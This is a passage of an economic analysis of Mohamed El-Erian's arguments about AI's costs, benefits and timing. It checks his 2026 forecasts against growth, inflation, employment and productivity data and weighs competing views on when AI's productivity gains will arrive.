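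That would help only if policy can remove the main obstacles. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a group of AI forecasters who expect the technology's errors and brittleness, and the difficulty of reorganising work, to slow businesses down. Subsidies and shared data standards wouldn't make an unreliable system reliable. In the survey that Allwork.Space reports, 53 percent of people who didn't use AI at work thought it didn't apply to their job. A diffusion policy would waste money on them if they are right, but training could do a lot of good if they are wrong.

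El-Erian's proposals are too general to settle this. In *El-Erian Warns Failure To Work 'With' AI Risks Fueling Political, Social Opposition*, Jain (2025) reports that in November 2025 he asked individuals to get better at using AI, companies to improve labour as well as replace it, governments to agree on basic standards, and AI firms to do more against misuse. In his September 2026 column, he adds "agile public-private partnerships". He gives no budget or target in either, and he doesn't say which sectors should come first.

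### Costs before benefits

El-Erian's September 2026 column is mostly about a problem of timing, because the costs of building AI arrive before most of the benefits.

One side effect is crowding out, when heavy borrowing by some makes credit more expensive for everyone else. Governments with large deficits already compete with companies for investors' money, and the owners of the biggest data centres now want far more of it. El-Erian adds that some of the largest foreign buyers of American securities have become less willing to buy, Japan and the Gulf states for domestic reasons and China and Canada for geopolitical ones. In November 2025 he said he would "worry less about the funding issues". By July 2026 he thought the bond market could meet the demand only at higher yields, as suggested by the title of the CNBC interview *There's no way this bond market can fund the markets' needs* (2026).

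When borrowing by large technology companies pushes up interest rates, households could pay more even if they don't use AI. On a 30-year mortgage of $300,000, a rise in the interest rate from 6 to 6.5 percent adds about $98 to the monthly payment. El-Erian said in October that tighter money would hurt housing and consumer credit more than large technology companies.

The mechanism is sound, but El-Erian doesn't estimate how much of the rise in borrowing costs comes from AI. Government deficits and weaker demand from foreign buyers would raise rates even without AI. But in Caballero's model, the savings of increasingly rich capital owners eventually lower borrowing costs, though this effect is small early in the boom.

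El-Erian is more careful about electricity, writing that extra demand has contributed to higher prices in parts of the United States and that the burden falls hardest on poorer households. New data centres can raise local prices when power stations and transmission lines can't expand as fast as demand, and regulators then have to decide how much of the cost other customers pay. But he names no region and gives no figures, so the size of this effect is as uncertain as the effect on mortgages.

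### Misuse and an industry-run regulator

In 2023 El-Erian quoted a 90-to-10 balance of benefits to harms. By November 2025 he put it at "eighty twenty, where the 20 can be really bad", and he warned more urgently about criminals and other bad actors and about the near absence of international standards.

He calls AI a "cooperative game", meaning that it will turn out well only if countries work together. In game theory, the term usually refers to a game in which players can make binding agreements, but he fears a situation in which they can't. Each country might prefer strict rules everywhere to lax rules everywhere, yet keep its own rules lax for fear that rivals will gain an advantage.

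The most concrete remedy in the September column is a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by a government agency, that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The AI body would be private and cooperative, with powers delegated by the state. It could draw on the industry's expertise and might act faster than a government department, but the companies it regulates could gain too much influence over it. It would do more to address misuse than crowding out or electricity prices, and an American body would not solve the problem of international cooperation.

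### Political opposition

El-Erian fears that these side effects will turn voters against AI and that their opposition will slow its adoption, delaying the benefits that might have won them over. He writes that both major American parties are leaning towards the populist side of the debate. The Yahoo Finance interview *Mohamed El-Erian's Fed warning* (June 2026) covers why public trust could become AI's biggest challenge. In *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*, Froman (2026) writes that debate about AI's downsides spread "like wildfire" that September, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading labs to pace the development of frontier AI.

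Some forms of opposition to AI could do much more harm to El-Erian's case than others. Blocking a data centre or slowing frontier research would not necessarily stop a hospital from using existing models, which he thinks are good enough for large gains. Slower frontier progress could give users time to catch up, although it might scare the optimistic investors who are paying for the boom. Distrust among workers and patients would do more direct damage, because it would keep AI out of the places where he most wants it.

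In *AI Is a Choice*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Imas, El-Erian and Manyika (2026) propose to win support by sharing the gains with workers and communities as well as AI labs, infrastructure developers and big companies. That would make cooperation more attractive to people who now see only higher bills. The concentration of wealth feeds opposition to AI, but in Caballero's model it also helps to finance the data centres. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, so moving income to them from capital owners would reduce saving and raise the return that investors demand.

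## When the gains should arrive, and what the data show

El-Erian rarely puts dates on his hopes for AI, but in a December 2025 column he set out how the US economy might fare in the coming year. He gave his central scenario a probability of no more than 50 percent, and thought a productivity boom and a volatile downturn were about equally likely. If those three outcomes cover everything, the boom and the downturn each had at least about a 25 percent chance, which is high for extreme outcomes.

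A month later, El-Erian (2026) gave the same odds for the world economy in *The twin ‘factories’ spurring global growth are both at risk*, published in the Financial Times. In the good outcome, which he compared with the 1990s, American AI and Chinese green technology would bring lasting faster growth, lighter debt burdens and a better distribution of wealth. He compared the bad outcome with the 1970s. It would bring stagflation (high inflation with weak growth), protectionism, and turmoil in bond and currency markets.

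### Three futures for 2026

El-Erian calls the central scenario for the US "Goldilocks-lite". In it, companies keep spending heavily on AI and begin to use it more in their own work, households keep buying, and inflation stays above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. In the boom scenario, faster adoption of AI and robots raises productivity across the economy early enough to hold inflation down. The downturn scenario starts with a shock, such as a sudden jump in bond yields or a policy mistake, rather than with households and firms running out of spending power.

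He set no numerical thresholds, so the table uses his descriptions.

| | Central case | Boom | Downturn | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Relatively strong | Accelerating | Damaged by shocks | 2.2% in the second quarter, 4.3% in the third (annualised) |
| Inflation | Above target | In check | High despite weak growth | 3.8% in October |
| Jobs | Roughly stagnant | – | – | About 71,000 more a month |
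| Interest rates | Lower | Much lower | Sudden jump in bond yields | Fed's rate up a quarter point |

The growth figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the inflation figure from Courtenay Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), and the jobs average from Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

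The central case fits best, but El-Erian wrongly expected the Fed to cut interest rates. It held its target range at 3.5 to 3.75 percent until at least July, and by 28 October the range was 3.75 to 4 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. GDP Grows at a 3.4% Annualized Rate in Third Quarter* (2026).

Growth in the third quarter was fast enough for El-Erian's boom, but inflation was far too high. The inflation doesn't prove that AI failed to expand the economy's capacity. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a San Francisco Fed briefing, Li (2026) attributes about 1.2 points of July's 3.7 percent inflation to energy, food and goods prices, but that still leaves 2.5 percent. In *AI’s productivity gains are years away*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank expects AI itself to add to inflation in the short and medium term. If Reid is right, El-Erian's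 boom could not come early in an investment surge, however good the technology.

The bond-market shock hadn't come by September either. In that month's column, El-Erian described the financing of AI as "relatively smooth" and noted that stock indices had reached record highs. Borrowing had become more expensive, but yields had not jumped suddenly, as he had feared they would.

These results don't settle whether his odds were sensible, because an event with a one-in-four chance usually doesn't happen, and a forecast that includes a boom, a slump and steady growth is hard to prove wrong. The American figures also cover only part of his global forecast. But they show that the United States, which he expected to be the main source of global growth, did not get the falling interest rates he hoped for.

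### Growth without jobs

El-Erian's central case included "the decoupling of employment from GDP", in which output grows while hiring stalls. In another January column, El-Erian (2026) wrote that this was already happening in the United States even though the adoption of AI and robots had barely begun.

El-Erian is right that hiring slowed while the economy kept growing. American employers added 1.46 million jobs in 2024 but only 181,000 in 2025, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). Hiring then picked up slightly, averaging 71,000 jobs a month in 2026 compared with 15,000 in 2025, although employment fell by 6,000 in November. Later revisions could change this picture, since the first estimate for 2025 was 584,000.

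Weak hiring alone does not show that AI is affecting the economy. If output grows by 2 percent with no increase in hours worked, productivity grows by 2 percent by definition, so weak hiring and higher productivity should not be counted as two separate signs of AI.

A shortage of workers explains much of why US unemployment fell even as employers cut jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million in the year to November and that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research told Xinhua that, with net immigration near zero, most estimates imply that 47,000 new jobs a month are enough to stop unemployment rising. Oxford Economics expects that number to fall close to zero, according to Fortune (2026). If AI were destroying jobs much faster than workers were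 leaving, unemployment should have risen.

Employers also want fewer new workers. Li infers from the steady unemployment rate that labour demand and supply have slowed together. Moody's Analytics blames government budget cuts, tariffs and business uncertainty for the weaker demand, according to AEI's *The AI Jobs ‘Bloodbath’ That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026). Some people may have left the labour force because they couldn't find work, in which case weak hiring is part of the reason the workforce is shrinking.

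Earlier overhiring matters most in technology. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients that the first job cuts in information and communication firms probably reversed pandemic hiring sprees. But the cuts continued while the industry boomed, and he concludes that AI is now contributing a lot to the industry's productivity. Overhiring is a good explanation for cuts in 2023, but a weaker one for cuts in each later year.

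Outside that industry, there is little sign that AI has eliminated many jobs. By June 2026 the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed, Rogelberg reports. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also sees no significant effect on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic sells AI and would benefit if people worried less about their jobs, but Yale's finding is consistent with his view. However, Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-service study, found that AI was hitting workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations especially hard. A loss concentrated in one age group could easily go unnoticed in national totals.

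According to the recruitment firm 4 Corner Resources, El-Erian has a somewhat different explanation. He thinks companies are restructuring before AI is ready and holding off on new hires. That could reduce hiring without AI doing any of the work, and output per hour would rise because the remaining staff were working harder. This is plausible, and if it is right, the recent productivity figures don't prove that the technology works.

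### The productivity J-curve

Even a useful technology can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 1,000 units a week. The firm moves five of them off production to train colleagues and reorganise records for AI, and the other 95 make 950 units. Statisticians count the hours of all 100 but don't count the better records and skills as output, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. A year later the five return to production and the new system lets everyone make 15 percent more than before. Output rises from 950 to 1,150 units, an apparent gain of 21 percent, although the true improvement is 15 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

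Spence, El-Erian's co-author, expected AI to follow this path and wrote in Gulf Times that the upswing had not started. The uneven adoption he fears would flatten the curve, delaying and reducing investors' returns.

Estevao (2026) explains in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that national accounts include the huge outlays on data centres but often treat the cost of training models, cleaning data and building applications as a running expense rather than an investment. GDP can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider benefits. The data centres included in the accounts raise capital per worker, so any dip should be easier to see in total factor productivity than in labour productivity.

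The J-curve is a reasonable theory, but people can use it to excuse almost any bad productivity figure, because a technology that will pay off in 2030 can look identical in 2026 to one that never will. The theory becomes useful only when someone says the dip has ended, as Brynjolfsson did in February.

### Has the upturn begun?

In a Financial Times essay that Ma cites, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its 1.4 percent average over the previous decade. He relied on the large downward revision to jobs, because if far fewer people had produced the same output, each must have produced more. He concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

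Revisions to the official data moved toward Brynjolfsson's view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in six successive quarters up to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. But its figure for productivity growth in 2025 as a whole was 2.1 percent, according to *Productivity Increased in Q4* in Used Car News. Brynjolfsson was right about the direction of the change but probably overstated its size.

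Frey replied in May that labour productivity had grown by just 0.2 percent over the year, by a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of "running people and machines harder". He compared this with headline growth of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025.

That label looks wrong. The series he links to, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, adjusts total factor productivity for how hard firms use labour and capital, but lists labour productivity separately without that adjustment. Frey also compares an annualised quarterly rate with growth over a full year. The comparable labour productivity figure, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, is 2.5 percent. The gap between 2.5 and 0.2 therefore includes extra capital per worker and changes in workers' skills, as well as people working harder.

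| Whose figure | What it measures | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | Labour productivity, own estimate | 2025 | 2.7% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Labour productivity, annual average | 2025 | 2.1% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Labour productivity | Year to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5% |
| Frey | Probably adjusted total factor productivity | Year on year, reported in May 2026 | 0.2% |
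| San Francisco Fed | Adjusted total factor productivity | Year to second quarter of 2026 | −0.4% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Labour productivity | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Frey's larger point still holds despite the mistake. Adjusted total factor productivity, which is closer to a measure of technology, got worse after he wrote, falling at an annual rate of more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Second-quarter output has since turned out stronger, but that would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the figure for the year. American technology is unlikely to have got worse, and errors in measurement could explain part of the fall. The Fed has to estimate effort because nobody measures it directly, and uncounted spending on reorganisation would also lower the series, as the J-curve predicts.

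Averages over longer periods are more reliable. By Li's figures, output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent in the boom of 1996 to 2004. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.7 percent a year in the recent period, compared with 0.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 2 percent during the boom. Its faster growth therefore accounts for about a fifth of the improvement since 2022. Much of the rest comes from more capital and more intensive use of workers and machines. Some of that capital is AI equipment, so AI has probably already raised labour productivity, but through firms' spending rather than better ways of working, and that kind of gain fades if the spending stops.

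Li also checked which industries the growth came from. Of the four that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed more to national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than it had between 2006 and 2019. If AI were already driving the improvement, the other three should have contributed more too.

Yet weak total factor productivity doesn't rule out a boom that has just begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long spells of fast and slow growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the chance of being in a fast spell is 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity. When the Fed's economists used only data up to 1997, labour productivity also looked more promising and the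 evidence was also inconclusive, even though a boom was under way. That is a good reason for patience, but it is only one precedent, and the estimates don't include the weak first half of 2026.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looks at profits instead. Between early 2023 and early 2026, profit margins at the seven largest technology companies rose from about 15 to 25 percent, while margins at the rest of the S&P 500 stayed around 10 percent (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*). Slok thinks that regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing routines will delay returns outside the technology sector, and that share prices could fall painfully in the meantime.

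Slok's evidence is a better guide to investors' returns than to productivity. If every insurer cuts its paperwork costs and competition forces all of them to lower prices, productivity rises while margins stay flat. The large technology companies can also earn more by selling AI even if their customers gain nothing from it.

The latest official release, from 5 November 2026, partly supports both sides. Labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, with output up 3.7 percent and hours up only 0.1 percent, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The next productivity estimate will probably be higher, because three weeks later the government raised its figure for third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Over the full year, though, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of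 Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is just below the 2.2 percent average since the end of 2019.

Productivity growth is better than in the 2010s, but it did not speed up further in the year after Brynjolfsson's harvest was supposed to begin. The same release puts labour's share of output at 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. That share was falling long before generative AI, so the record low is weak evidence about AI, but it is a poor starting point for the better distribution of wealth in El-Erian's 1990s scenario.

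### How fast change could come

The statistics lag behind both the technology and its use, so forecasts of when the gains will arrive depend heavily on what people think holds AI back. Two forecasts from November 2026, neither of them El-Erian's, differ on this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly and transform the economy, but they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace more than AI's abilities will. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

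Patel changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer can check every line of a proof. Most office work can't be checked this way. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and Frey calls the economic cost a "verification tax". If AI takes minutes to draft a brief that a lawyer would need four hours to write, but the lawyer spends three hours checking it, the firm saves less than an hour. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to deal with a court filing full of invented citations, which opposing counsel found before the firm's own reviewers did.

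Frey's argument is stronger than some of his evidence. He cites a trial in which AI made experienced programmers about 19 percent slower, but they used tools from early 2025, and AI agents have improved a lot since then. Brynjolfsson has found a small group of heavy users who finish work in hours that used to take weeks. AI as good as the best experts could also do much of the checking. But someone would still have to take legal responsibility for the result, and courts, insurers and regulators change their rules more slowly than labs release models.

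El-Erian gave a boom in 2026 perhaps a one-in-four chance. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, that timing was years too early. Productivity growth could stay near 2 percent for some time while firms retrain workers and reorganise one by one, and this would not disprove his long-run case. People would also pay more for credit and electricity for longer before they saw much benefit. By September, El-Erian sounded less hopeful about timing and placed the main benefits in the longer term.

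If Patel is right, AI's abilities will stop being the main limit on productivity gains before 2030, and the gains could arrive suddenly. But Patel forecasts what AI will be able to do, not how much work employers will give it. Korinek and colleagues show how much adoption matters. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Growth that fast would ease the public debt burden far more than El-Erian's 1990s comparison suggests, but it would leave many workers worse off.
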